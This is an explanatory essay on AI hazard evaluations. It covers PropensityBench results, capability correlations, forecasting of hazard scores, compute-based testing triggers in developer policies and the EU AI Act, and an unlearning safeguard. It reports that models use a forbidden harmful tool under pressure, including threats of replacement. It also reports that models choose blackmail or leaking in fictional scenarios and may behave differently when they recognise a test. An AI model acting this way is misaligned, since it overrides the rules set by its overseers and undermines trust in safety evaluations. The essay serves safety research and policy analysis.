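A model's willingness to do something dangerous may have little to do with its capability. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 models, using 979 scenarios about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (an AI copying itself or gaining resources without permission).

In each scenario, the model acts as an agent with a task and two tools for completing it. The instructions forbid one tool and describe the damage it would do. The permitted tool always returns an error. The model then receives up to 12 messages that put increasing pressure on it, such as a closer deadline, mounting losses or a threat to replace it. Its score is the share of scenarios in which it uses the forbidden tool at any point. The forbidden tool is simulated and needs no input, so a weak model can use it as easily as a strong one.

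The table gives scores for six of the models. In the last column, the forbidden tool has a harmless-sounding name but the warnings are the same.

| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
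| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Sehwag and colleagues compared these results with ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The correlation between a model's rating and its safety (100 minus its score under pressure) was about 0.10. They conclude that capability and willingness are largely separate.

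The correlation only weakly supports that conclusion, because with 12 models its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.50 to 0.64. LMArena ratings are also an imperfect measure of capability. In the 2024 sample of chat models, ratings from the same site had a correlation of only 0.62 with the capabilities score. The individual scores are stronger evidence. OpenAI o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both among the leading models of their time, so a difference in general capability can't explain why o3 used the forbidden tool in about a tenth of scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in almost four fifths.

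Not knowing the rules wasn't the problem either. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time. They would have scored almost the same as each other on a written test of the rules.

The setup is artificial because the permitted tool never works, so a well-behaved model can only give up or keep failing. It also measures whether a model breaks rules to finish its own task, not whether it helps a user who wants a weapon. A model that breaks rules in this test could still refuse to help such a user, or the reverse.

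More capable models did worse on some other tests of behaviour. Among the 21 models for which Wang and colleagues had the relevant scores, those with higher MMLU and GPQA scores chose blackmail or leaking more often in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of 0.44 (an approximate 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.73). In the 2024 sample, jailbreaks also succeeded somewhat more often against more capable chat models. Whether safeguards keep pace with capability varies with the behaviour and, above all, with the developer, so the evidence doesn't support a general rule either way.

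### Forecasting a hazard score

General benchmark scores are much more widely available than hazard test scores, so evaluators can use them to estimate hazard scores that nobody has measured. Epoch AI found in June 2025 that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no information about biological risk tests. Companies that tested their models often used private tests, which made it hard to know how one company's model would do on another company's test. A forecast from general scores could at least show which untested models deserve attention.

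Such forecasts are rougher than the correlations suggest. If two scores have an ordinary correlation of *r*, using one to predict the other leaves a typical error of

√(1 − *r*²) × the spread of the score being predicted.

If general capability scores and hazard scores have a correlation of 0.875, the typical error in forecasting one from the other is 0.48 times the spread of the scores being forecast. For hazard scores that typically differ from their average by 12 points, the forecast will typically be off by about six. Among leading models of similar age, where the correlation might be 0.6, the forecast removes only a fifth of the error. It can distinguish models from different generations, but it can't replace testing a new leading model.

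### Deciding when to run costly tests

Laboratory trials and expert attempts to break a model's safeguards take far more time and money than an exam, so developers have looked for signs that it is time to repeat them. In the first version of its safety framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so tripling the compute and making the algorithms three times as efficient increases it ninefold.

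Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set out a similar rule, with a simpler check first. The company would run full tests if automated tests in risk-related fields showed progress equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up. Otherwise, it considered further testing unnecessary, although a senior official could still order it.

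The company has since dropped the fixed multiple. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to reporting on the risks of all its public models every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis whenever it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. General capability is still the trigger, but the policy gives no figure for "significantly". This lets the company use judgement when old benchmarks saturate, but makes the commitment harder for outsiders to check.

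Using a fixed multiple means assuming that dangerous abilities grow smoothly enough for tests at regular intervals to catch them. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it couldn't confidently predict how far a model was from a danger threshold, and that it hadn't designed its tests in one field to cover the sixfold gap its policy required. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. Mythos Preview's jump in exploit writing shows why that assumption needs regular checking.

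Governments have used raw compute to decide which models need more oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer has extra duties. Under the Act's code of practice, developers are expected to run lighter tests at trigger points during development and a full risk assessment before release, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

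Compute is easy to define in law but is becoming a worse guide to how hazardous a model is. Beam's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, yet Beam came first among 13 open models on a test of practical work with dangerous pathogens. Its later reinforcement learning may have pushed the total over the threshold, but outsiders find that part of the compute hardest to estimate, which is another problem with relying on compute. Better training methods will also let more capable models stay below any fixed threshold.

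Any trigger based on general capability will miss a model that is unusually strong in one hazardous field. To catch such models, developers could run short hazard tests on every major version and use the general score only to decide when to run the expensive ones. WMDP and the text questions from VCT cost little to run. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" in some fields to help it spot less extreme risks sooner.

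Missing such a model could have serious consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies and governments rely partly on these evaluations to make decisions about model releases. It also warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently, which would affect both cheap and expensive tests.

### Comparing a model before and after a safeguard

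Hazard scores are most useful for comparing two versions of one model, because general capability then stays nearly constant. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) introduces a method that redirects a model's internal activations as it runs, without changing its parameters. On Zephyr-7B, the method lowered WMDP cyber accuracy from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to guessing, while MMLU fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%.

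A residual shows how much of the drop comes from a general loss of ability. Between Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, each extra point on MMLU went with about 0.2 points on WMDP cyber. On that rough basis, the small loss on MMLU would explain less than 0.2 points of the 16.6-point fall in cyber, so nearly all of the fall is specific to the hazardous subject. However, the lower score doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. The safeguard leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so anyone running an open model could leave the safeguard off.

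Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such controlled comparisons. They cite work on image classifiers, where early measures of robustness to corrupted pictures adjusted for general ability, but later researchers gradually moved to measures that didn't. They give a similar warning about the Brier score, which rewards a model for giving accurate probabilities. Researchers can use it to compare methods fairly on a single model, but across chat models its correlation with plain accuracy was 0.955.

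A company could exaggerate a safeguard's effect on WMDP scores by comparing a protected model with a stronger, unprotected one. For example, it could replace a large model with a small one, add a safeguard, and credit the safeguard with the whole fall in accuracy on WMDP's hazardous-knowledge questions. To show the safeguard's own effect, the company would need to publish WMDP and general capability scores for the same model with the safeguard on and off.
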